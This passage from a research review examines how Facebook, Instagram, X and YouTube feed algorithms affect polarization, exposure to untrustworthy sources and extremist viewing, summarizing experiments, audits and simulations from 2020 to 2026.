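On a typical day, treated participants saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 for the control group. Their time on Facebook did not change significantly. They engaged with like-minded posts at a higher rate than the control group did, and with posts from the other side at a lower rate.

None of the eight main attitude measures changed significantly, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The study could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD, about as much as it grows in a year on its long-run trend in the US. The researchers also found no effect in any of the planned subgroups, such as people with extreme views or those whose feeds had been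 the most one-sided.

This experiment is the project's best evidence against the idea that like-minded feeds quickly polarize the people who read them. It is weaker evidence on whether they did so in the past. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because increasing it would have been harder to justify, and they note that an increase might do more harm than a decrease does good. The experiment also didn't change who saw what the participants shared, though in Shaw's account people share divisive news because they expect mostly supporters to see it.

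### The heavily exposed few

The most recent experiment, published in July 2026, directly targeted sources of false information. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, found that the average user saw little from such sources. They supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026). But 23% of Facebook users, or 53 million accounts, received about 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources on the platform. For the 2.5% of users most exposed, it made up at least 14% of what they saw there.

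Most exposure to untrustworthy sources came from those people had chosen to follow, not from reshares. This is compatible with the finding about long chains because the two studies counted different things. Untrustworthy sources are by definition Pages, Groups and websites, so people usually see their posts by following them. False posts by ordinary users have no such source to follow. A feed restricted to friends would remove most of the exposure to untrustworthy sources but leave much of the exposure to false posts by ordinary users.

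The researchers then removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, over the same three months as the other experiments. Those volunteers saw about 70% less of this content in their feeds on both platforms. Their total daily views of it fell by less, from 5.6 to 2.6 on Facebook. None of the ten planned outcomes, which included belief in false claims, polarization and trust in the media, changed measurably on either platform. The same was true of people who had previously seen the most content from untrustworthy sources, though the estimates for them are less precise.

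In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, calls the work good science but warns against reading too much into it. The finding that exposure was rare covers only sources that fact-checkers had caught twice, and fact-checkers published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. Misleading posts about COVID vaccines that nobody had flagged had an estimated 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught. The treatment also removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, at a time when Facebook's emergency measures were already reducing false content for everyone.

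Rizoiu's first objection is the strongest because it applies to the main finding as well as the experiment. The experiment removed few false posts, partly because the feeds contained few. It therefore can't show how seeing many false posts would affect someone.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, had already argued that public debate exaggerates how much false content people see. Large totals are misleading unless they are compared with everything people saw. Facebook said that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts. Budak and colleagues also argue that audience demand matters more than algorithms, because the people who see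 the most false and extreme content tend to seek it out.

Two of the five authors, Brendan Nyhan and Emily Thorson, also worked on the 2020 experiments, so the two sets of research are not fully independent. A separate study, *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. Garrett tracked two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not linked to a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

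Budak and colleagues think the problem matters even though average exposure is low, because the risk is greatest among the minority who are most exposed. They want platforms to report what these people see and to be accountable for tools, such as subscriptions and payments, that help extreme publishers build an audience and profit from it. They think the risk may be worse outside the US and Western Europe, where platforms moderate less and researchers have little data.

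The 2020 numbers support this focus, though Budak and colleagues' word "fringe" fits only some of them. The top 2.5% of US Facebook users were nearly 6 million people, and the 23% who received most of the untrustworthy content were closer to an ordinary part of the public. Magdalena Wojcieszak, who worked on the 2026 study, says in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who encounter such content already hold strong views, which may lead them to look for it. That could explain why removing it from their feeds for three months changed nothing, but the content could still have helped form or maintain those views.

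Experiments of this size are also poorly suited to detecting rare harms. If false posts moved one user in 100,000 to violence, a treated group of 8,000 would probably include no such person, but a platform with 231 million US users would have more than 2,000. The experiments cannot detect changes in what people choose to publish either, which is where Munger expects the largest effects. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes the same point about the supply of false information.

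In April 2025, Meta ended outside fact-checking in the US and the strikes it used to identify untrustworthy sources, so it could no longer run the 2026 study's intervention there. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure to these sources could rise considerably. If it has, the low averages from 2020 would understate current exposure on Facebook.

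## X's For You and Following feeds

X, known as Twitter until July 2023, has two main feeds. Following shows posts from accounts the user follows, and until November 2025 it showed them newest first. For You, the default, ranks posts by predicted engagement and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In a 2023 experiment, people who moved from Following to For You became more conservative on several political questions, while people who moved the other way hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that For You leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts then appear in Following too.

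### What changes when a user switches feeds

X published much of the code behind For You in March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how the feed worked. Each time someone opened it, the software gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts that person didn't follow. It scored each post by the usual weighted sum of the predicted chance of each reaction, with a weight of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A 2% chance of a reply therefore added as much to a post's score as a 54% chance of a like.

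Switching from Following to For You therefore changed both which posts could appear and their order. This was a bigger change than in the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which mostly changed only the order.

### Seven weeks on an assigned feed

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% were using For You and 24% Following. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

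This design produced two experiments. Among people who started on Following, the researchers compared 580 who moved to For You with 626 who stayed. Among people who started on For You, they compared 1,841 who moved to Following with 1,918 who stayed. The Meta experiment included only the second kind of comparison, in which people lost their ranked feed.

In the first comparison, people who moved to For You were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (42.5% against 37.8%). They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25.2% against 19.6%), and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky positively. They were also 5.2 points less likely to have cut down their use of X.

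The table gives the effects in SD, after the researchers combined related survey questions into indexes.

| Outcome | Following to For You | For You to Following |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes above, combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
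| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first five effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. The combined effect on attitudes is small, and its 95% confidence interval is wide (0.04 to 0.21 SD) because it is estimated from about 1,200 people rather than the full sample. It is still the strongest experimental evidence so far that a platform's own ranked feed can change political opinions.

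The opinions moved in one direction, but people didn't become more polarized, meaning more attached to a party or colder towards the other side. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about ±0.035 SD for the index of partisanship and affective polarization, which rules out a large jump in seven weeks but not a slow build-up over years. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are more rigid than views on current events. They can still change, though, since a separate experiment that moved hostile posts up or down in X feeds did affect affective polarization.

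The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If it is real, For You mostly persuaded people who were already open to conservative arguments.

### What For You added and removed

To see what each feed contained, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under both settings. Several hundred agreed. A language model labelled the posts by politics and type of account, and the researchers checked its labels against those of human readers.

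| | Following | For You |
|---|---|---|
| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |
| Political posts | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The biggest political change by far was the drop in news. For You cut posts from news organizations by more than half, while it increased conservative posts by under three in a hundred. Posts from activists replaced some of the missing news. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure false information.

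People on X follow journalists, politicians and entertainers, and a typical Following feed in 2023 was roughly one-quarter news, so neither feed consisted mainly of posts from friends. The experiment compared posts from accounts that users had chosen with a mixture of posts from chosen and recommended accounts. It provides little evidence about feeds of friends and family.

### How the recommender changed the social graph

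About half the participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed at the end of the study. Among people who started on Following, those who moved to For You were more likely to follow conservative accounts (by 0.17 SD), especially conservative activists (by 0.18 SD). They were no more or less likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Among people who started on For You, moving to Following didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

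Gauthier and colleagues use this to explain why the effects ran in only one direction. Someone on For You sees a post by an activist she doesn't follow, likes it and follows the account. From then on, the activist's posts are connected content. If she later switches to Following, posts from accounts she doesn't follow disappear, but the activist's stay.

A newest-first feed can magnify the effect of these choices. Suppose a man follows 40 accounts that each post 5 times a day, for a total of 200 posts. For You then leads him to follow two activists who each post 25 times a day. They make up about 5% of the accounts he follows but 20% of the 250 posts he receives each day.

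The browser data fit this account. After seven weeks, the researchers compared what people's Following feeds contained, whichever feed they had been using. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had moved to For You than for those who had stayed on Following. The share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher. There was no such difference before the experiment began. These estimates come from the small group who ran the extension, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

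The explanation has gaps, however. The researchers never switched the same people to For You and then back to Following, so they did not observe whether changed opinions lasted. Only 556 people who started on Following shared their lists of followed accounts, and the share who followed any conservative account rose only from 8.0% to 11.7%. That increase is probably too small to explain the whole shift in opinion, much of which may have come directly from the posts people saw on For You.

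People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from people who accept the default. In this sample, those who chose it were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire to control one's feed, could explain part of the asymmetry.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same process could explain the null result on Meta's platforms, since people there may already have followed the accounts that ranking had promoted. This explanation is less convincing for Facebook in 2020, because its feed, apart from reshares, drew on accounts that users had already chosen, so they had far fewer chances to discover new ones than on For You.

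Researchers often treat a chronological feed as a neutral baseline, but a user's list of followed accounts may partly reflect what a recommender showed her in earlier years. This complicates any comparison between friend-based and interest-based feeds. A law that required platforms to offer a chronological feed would leave those lists unchanged.

### What people engage with and what they want

In February 2023, shortly before the experiment, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited the posts that For You favoured, as reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first 10 posts that the engagement ranking would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also fetched the 10 newest posts from accounts the person followed. Each participant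 then rated all of these posts in random order.

The differences between the ranked posts and the newest posts were larger than those in the later experiment on attitudes. The ranked posts were angrier by 0.47 SD, and by 0.75 SD among political posts. Ranked political posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side by 0.17 SD and better about their own by 0.08 SD.

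Readers reported these reactions to single posts moments after reading them. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization after seven weeks, so the feelings may fade quickly or be too weak to change answers to a general question about the other party. Milli and colleagues, like Munger, point out that ranking may change what people write, in which case their comparison would understate the harm.

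Participants in the audit also said whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" each post. Across all posts, they slightly preferred the ranked selection, by 0.06 SD, but among political posts they preferred the newest-first selection, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, so on politics the feed held people's attention with posts they wanted less than the newest ones. This is relevant to compulsive use, although participants were not asked whether they had tried to use Twitter less.

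Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly 20 posts by those answers, counting "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the top 10. These lists were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked ones, mainly because they had fewer posts from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Ranking posts by what people say they want may therefore make a feed calmer but more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, hostility fell sharply without making the lists more one-sided.

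Most participants were young or Democratic, or both, and 20 posts are a very small pool to re-sort. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) got a similar result with its own browser extension. It found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotional and toxic posts, as well as followed accounts from the user's own community.

The audit by Milli and colleagues, like the 2023 experiment, compared feeds that could differ both in which posts they drew from and in how they ordered them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the order. The researchers studied 715 American users in the autumn of 2024, looking only at posts from accounts each person followed, and tested which of those posts were more likely to appear in For You. They compared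 the values expressed in the posts, such as tradition, caring or protecting nature, with the values each user said they held.

The measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between people's own values and the posts of accounts they followed was 0.30. The correlation between their values and the posts that ranking amplified was −0.15. People had therefore chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, and the ranking then favoured those accounts' less well-matched posts. The correlation for amplified posts was −0.23 for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans.

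Epstein and colleagues think replies could be responsible. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. If a Democrat replies to posts in order to argue with them, a ranking that counts a reply as 27 likes will show her more posts to argue with. The evidence for this loop is thin, because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of those, or roughly 65, were replies. They say testing it would require an experiment.

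### Why false information spreads on X

Li and Gao blame a different feature of the same score, which is that it is a sum. High predictions for likes and reposts can therefore make up for a low prediction for replies. They argue that this helps false information, which people tend to pass on without much thought. They studied 40 million posts about the 2024 US election and labelled posts by the websites linked in them, using a published list of unreliable sources and a hand-picked list of mainstream news outlets.

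Some of the evidence is observed rather than simulated. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes on those linking to unreliable sites, compared with 46% on those linking to mainstream sites. On average, posts linking to unreliable sites got about a third as many views as posts linking to mainstream sites. The study therefore shows that unreliable links attracted a different mix of reactions, which the score might reward more than it should. Despite its title, it doesn't show that false information travelled faster on X in 2024.

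To test this, the researchers built a simulation of X's ranking. They kept the predictions fixed and changed only the rule for combining them. Their preferred rule multiplies the usual score by a gate:

gated score = S × σ((S_slow − θ) / s)

S is the usual weighted sum, and S_slow is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes. θ is a threshold, and s sets how sharply the gate closes. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when S_slow equals θ. Suppose post A has a 60% chance of a like, a 50% chance of a repost and a 5% chance of a reply. It scores 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.675 = 1.475. Post B, with chances of 20%, 10% and 9%, scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.215 = 1.415 and ranks lower. With θ at 1 and s at 0.5, the gate lowers A's score to about 0.51 and B's to about 0.86, so B ranks higher.

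In the simulation, the gate cut the share of exposure going to posts with unreliable links by about 5% when θ was 1 and 8% when it was 2. An 8% cut would lower a share of 20% to about 18.4%. Changing the weights while keeping the sum widened the advantage of unreliable links over mainstream ones for 74% of the 2,083 sets of weights. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5, but in the simulation they did not change the gap by a statistically significant amount.

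The simulation reproduced the observed split of views between reliable and unreliable links quite closely, which is somewhat reassuring. But only about 2% of the posts had a label, and a false claim without a link counted as neither reliable nor unreliable. The rule also assumes that replies are a sign of thought, which is in some tension with the results from Epstein and colleagues. If people often reply to posts to attack them, a rule that requires replies could reduce unreliable links while promoting arguments, much as Facebook's heavy weighting of comments seems to have done in 2018.

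### A simulated switch to chronological feeds

An experiment on a few thousand people can't show what would happen if a whole country's feeds became chronological. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate this with a model of Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. The model predicts how often each user will retweet each politician or news outlet in a given month, based on what the user and similar users retweeted the month before and how much each politician or outlet posted. In 54 of 55 months, it predicted retweets more accurately than a forecast that nothing would change. The exception was March 2020, when Italy locked down.

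The researchers then simulated a chronological feed by letting users see only the politicians and outlets they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often each posted. Users retweeted 1.5 fewer times per month on average and spread their attention over more sources. Segregation, the degree to which politicians and outlets form groups with separate audiences, fell in every simulation. When only 10% of users, chosen at random, had the chronological feed, segregation still fell in 86% of simulations.

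The result comes entirely from a simulation that leaves out the process that mattered most in the 2023 experiment. Simulated users can never start retweeting someone new, so a recommender cannot add accounts to their social graph. The model also assumes that people would view as many posts as before, although Facebook and Instagram users spent less time on chronological feeds. The simulation suggests that ranking concentrates users on the favourites of people like them, but it does not show how much of that pattern would remain after years of recommendations had shaped whom people follow.

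### X in 2023 and since

The 2023 results reflect X at a time when it was unusually political and Elon Musk had owned it for less than a year. The experiment predates Musk's open campaigning for Trump, whom he endorsed in July 2024. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content long before Musk bought the company, so his ownership is an incomplete explanation. A ranking that amplified both sides equally might have moved opinions in both directions, or produced no average shift. X can also change its ranking without telling researchers, even during an experiment.

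X has since changed both feeds. In November 2025, it began using its AI model, Grok, to rank posts in Following (Techlife News, 2025). Social Media Today noted that neither feed was chronological by default any longer. Musk said users could still choose the unfiltered chronological order, but PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in February that this had become harder in the mobile app, while the website still offered a simple choice between "Popular" and "Recent".

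In July 2026 X gave more prominence to posts from people who follow each other, according to Hutchinson's *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (2026). This moved For You slightly back towards the social graph. In October Musk described new models that better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) cautions that the effect on feeds is unclear. More weight on reading time might reduce the reward for posts that provoke replies, but it could also favour posts that people find hardest to stop reading.

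X now has a chronological Following feed, a ranked Following feed and For You. Researchers could use them to separate the effect of the order of posts from the effect of the pool they are drawn from, a question the 2023 experiment left open. Comparing the two Following feeds would test the effect of order, since both draw on the same pool. Comparing ranked Following with For You would come close to testing the effect of the pool alone.

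## YouTube's subscriptions and recommendations

YouTube shows people videos from channels they subscribe to and videos its software recommends, so researchers can study both on one platform. Most have asked whether subscriptions or recommendations lead viewers to extreme or one-sided political videos. In the United States, subscribers accounted for most viewing of extremist channels, and recommendations seldom brought in new viewers. The best evidence dates from after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations to show less of this material.

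Subscribing to a channel is like following an account on X, so these studies provide little evidence about friend-based feeds. Subscriptions and recommendations also overlap, because many of the videos YouTube recommends on its homepage and beside the video that is playing come from channels the user subscribes to.

### The rabbit hole claim

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube may be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st ...". She argued that its recommendations kept escalating, so that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish this "rabbit hole" claim from the milder claim that recommendations create filter bubbles. In a rabbit hole, recommendations match what a person already watches and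 also become more extreme over time.

YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70% of the time people spend watching. In 2019 it began reducing recommendations of videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later reported a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. Outsiders can't recreate the earlier system to check whether Tufekci was right about it.

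### Who watched extremist channels

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, tracked 1,181 American adults who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. The researchers oversampled heavy YouTube users and people with resentful views about race or gender, then weighted the results to resemble the adult population. The extension recorded which videos people opened, which ones YouTube recommended beside them, and whether the button on each page read "Subscribe" or "Subscribed".

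The researchers used lists by academics, journalists and campaign groups to label 290 channels as extremist, including the white supremacist David Duke's. They labelled another 322 as "alternative", meaning that they present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The largest of these was Joe Rogan's.

| | Alternative | Extremist | Mainstream news |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who watched at least one video | 15% | 6% | 44% |
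| Share of all video views | 3.0% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Views by people subscribed to a channel of that type | 92.9% | 84.7% | 62% |
| Views that followed a page outside YouTube | 52.4% | 46.6% | 41.7% |

Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Among people who watched any extremist video, those who subscribed to such a channel averaged 15 minutes a week, compared with 0.04 minutes for the rest. External links also led viewers to extremist videos, though such links were only somewhat more common for extremist videos than for ordinary ones. About 9% of extremist views came immediately after a visit to an alternative social media site such as Gab or 4chan.

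Viewers of extremist channels tended to hold hostile views about women. Participants had answered a 2018 survey that included a five-point scale of hostile sexism. The researchers' model predicts that someone at the bottom of the scale would watch extremist channels for 0.08 minutes a week, and someone at the top for 51 minutes. The viewing took place in 2020, so it can't have caused the survey answers, but videos these people saw before 2018 could have.

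Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time.

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new video was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Person did not subscribe to the new video's channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

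The share of visits understates the effect a single recommendation can have. If a woman follows a recommendation to an extremist video, subscribes and watches 50 more, only the first view counts as a rabbit hole, and the other 50 count as views by a subscriber. The share of participants is more informative. Three percent of the roughly 250 million Americans who use YouTube would be 7.5 million people in about five months, although only a third of the participants in that 3% reached an extremist channel rather than an alternative one.

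Recommendations also helped people who were already interested in extremist videos find more. Of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos, 41% led to other extremist videos. People who subscribed to no extremist channel accounted for about half of the clicks on recommendations to such channels, but only 15% of the views.

Still, the viewing was concentrated among people who had chosen these channels. Facebook users in 2020 also saw posts from untrustworthy sources mostly because they followed those sources. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, says in Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023) that YouTube is hosting such content "for free and funneling it to subscribers". A feed limited to subscriptions would not have protected these viewers, and it might have shown them a larger share of extremist videos than a mixed feed did. But the data don't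 show how people first found the channels. On X, recommendations led some people to follow new activists, and YouTube's recommendations may have led some viewers to extremist channels before 2019.

### Counterfactual bots

Viewing records alone don't show how much recommendations influenced what people watched. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's influence from viewers' own choices. They drew sequences of 120 watched YouTube videos from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. They chose 125 of these histories, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels.

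For each history, they set up four automated accounts, or bots. All four first watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each. For the next 60 videos, the bots behaved differently:

- The control bot kept watching what the real person had watched.
- The second bot always played the top video in the sidebar.
- The third bot picked a random video from the sidebar.
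- The fourth bot picked a random video from the homepage.

The researchers scored each video by its channel's politics, with 0 as neutral and positive scores as right-wing. They defined the person's preference as:

preference = average score of the person's videos − average score of the recommended videos

Suppose a man's next 60 videos average 0.15 and the bot that follows the sidebar averages 0.05. The difference of 0.10 counts as his preference for more partisan videos than YouTube recommended. If the bot had averaged 0.20, the difference would have been negative, which would suggest that the recommendations were pushing him to the right.

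The differences were positive for all three rules, small for centrists and largest for heavy far-right viewers. For the top sidebar video, each extra far-right video in the first 60 widened the difference by about 0.003, so 20 of them would add 0.06, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation in channel scores. Recommendations did not become more extreme as the bots continued. A separate run with far-left viewers gave similar results.

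In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the homepage took longer to adjust.

The researchers also tested the effect of subscriptions. They took the bots that copied the 17 heaviest far-right viewers and subscribed them to those viewers' three most-visited channels, but the results barely changed. This is compatible with the 2020 data because those bots picked videos only from the sidebar and homepage, while real viewers of extremist videos often go straight to a channel's page.

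The comparison treats a real person's viewing as free choice, even though YouTube had been recommending videos to that person for years. More bots wouldn't fix this. People also don't pick recommendations at random, so a man who sees two far-right videos among 30 in the sidebar may click on just those two. The experiment therefore shows that a passive viewer would see less extreme videos than these people did, which is strong evidence against a constant push to extremes, but not what they would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything. The researchers also had no data from phones, and they sped up the viewing.

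### Audits that disagree

Other researchers have used bots or volunteers to record what YouTube recommends, and their results vary with the study design. Haroon and colleagues built 100,000 automated accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Recommendations mostly matched each account's politics. For right-leaning accounts, according to UC Davis, they often came from channels that promote extremism or conspiracy theories. As the accounts followed more recommendations, the average slant for the most right-wing ones rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. This looks more like a filter bubble than a rabbit hole. Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that these accounts watched far more extreme content than any real user does.

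*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) found mild echo chambers that came mainly from users' own choices. When participants followed click rules instead of their own taste, ideological differences between the videos YouTube offered them largely disappeared, according to The NESS (2026), a blog. YouTube did recommend more and more videos on the same topic. It also moved everyone, including liberals, toward moderately conservative videos. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 bots, found instead that the recommendations leaned left.

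A French audit complicates the American findings. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) ran bots through more than 12,000 sessions during the 2022 presidential campaign. Each bot had no viewing history or subscriptions, opened a random video in YouTube's News section and let autoplay choose the next four. Among the politicians whose videos YouTube recommended, the far left and far right dominated from the first step, and centrists almost never appeared. Videos by established news outlets fell by 28.6% between the first step and the fifth, while videos by creators native to YouTube rose by 27.5%.

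The size of the political imbalance is uncertain. Figeac and colleagues report about 595,000 recommendations of far-left and far-right figures, but only roughly 300,000 for all YouTube creators, a group that includes those figures. Their statistical models contain about 103,000 recommendations of these figures. On either count, centre-left, centrist and centre-right politicians had only a few hundred each. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether YouTube favoured the extremes or whether politicians such as Jean-Luc Mélenchon published more. Still, a new viewer in France with no subscriptions could encounter the political extremes through recommendations alone.

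The evidence on conspiracy videos is somewhat reassuring. Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes*, mapped 154,311 recommendations among 15,455 videos and found that conspiracy videos formed small networks with relatively few links. YouTube recommended videos with more views more often, but a video's emotional tone made no difference.

### A replica of YouTube

None of these audits measured whether recommendations change anyone's mind. Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched a first video, then chose each next one from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. For half of them, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the other half, two took the same side and two took the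 opposite side.

The researchers recruited 8,883 American adults for four studies but excluded many from the analysis, mostly for taking part twice or not engaging. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with a video from either side.

The slanted recommendations led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often, but opinions barely changed. In one study, the slanted version made conservatives' views on the minimum wage 0.03 more conservative on a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and it shifted the views of moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Neither effect appeared in a nearly identical study with participants from another recruitment service. Trust in the media and affective polarization did not detectably change.

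Liu and colleagues designed the fourth study to test the rabbit hole directly. Participants watched an assigned series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme series had no additional effect on opinions. Whether moderates watched liberal or conservative videos did affect their opinions, so the study could detect persuasion.

Participants watched for about 23 minutes on average. That is long for a persuasion experiment, but people worry about YouTube's effect over months or years of videos selected for one person, and the replica did not personalize its recommendations. The two versions also differed by only one recommendation in four. The study is good evidence against quick mass radicalization, but weak evidence about slow change. It provides little evidence about compulsive use, though the slanted version lengthened sessions by 7 minutes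 for one group of moderates and shortened them by 5 for another.

### People who did become more extreme

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) followed people for longer in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveying 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later. They asked how willing people were to support illegal or violent action for their views on issues such as abortion, then compared the viewing of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with that of 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The videos the first group watched contained 13% more grievance language and 7% more angry language. The channels this group favoured published much angrier videos, and changes in what channels published tended to drive what people watched more than the reverse.

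This is a correlation in a small group, and the researchers had no record of recommendations. The group's exposure to angry and grievance-filled videos also fell over the year as their views hardened, which doesn't fit a steady move toward more extreme videos. The result supports Munger's emphasis on what creators produce, which neither the bots nor the replica could capture.

Some extremists say YouTube's recommendations radicalized them. One, an activist in the British far-right group Patriotic Alternative, says in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) that the algorithm played him a six-hour pro-Hitler film while he did his washing. Such accounts depend on memory and may shift responsibility, but people like him are too rare to show up in a study of a few thousand people. Tony Karas, who studied the group, says the group itself also keeps its members involved.

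### Shorts and younger viewers

Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, gives viewers less choice. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed recommendations from clips about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's 2024 election. The topic changed almost immediately, usually to entertainment, and watching for longer made the drift more sustained. The team simulated 50 recommendations for each of more than 2,100 starting videos, according to Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content*. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, found that Shorts shifted to engaging but less varied videos sooner than YouTube's long-form format.

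A feed that drops politics can still show harmful videos. For *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026) set up accounts for imaginary 13- and 18-year-olds and scrolled through Shorts without searching or liking anything. They judged 15% of the videos shown to the younger accounts harmful, compared with about 8% for the older ones, and the first harmful video appeared after three minutes on average. They had only two accounts for each age, chose the loosest parental settings, and counted mild cases, such as satire on sensitive subjects, as harmful. They also cite an earlier ten-account audit of what boys and young men see, in which 61.5% of Shorts contained problematic material such as anti-feminist or racist messages.

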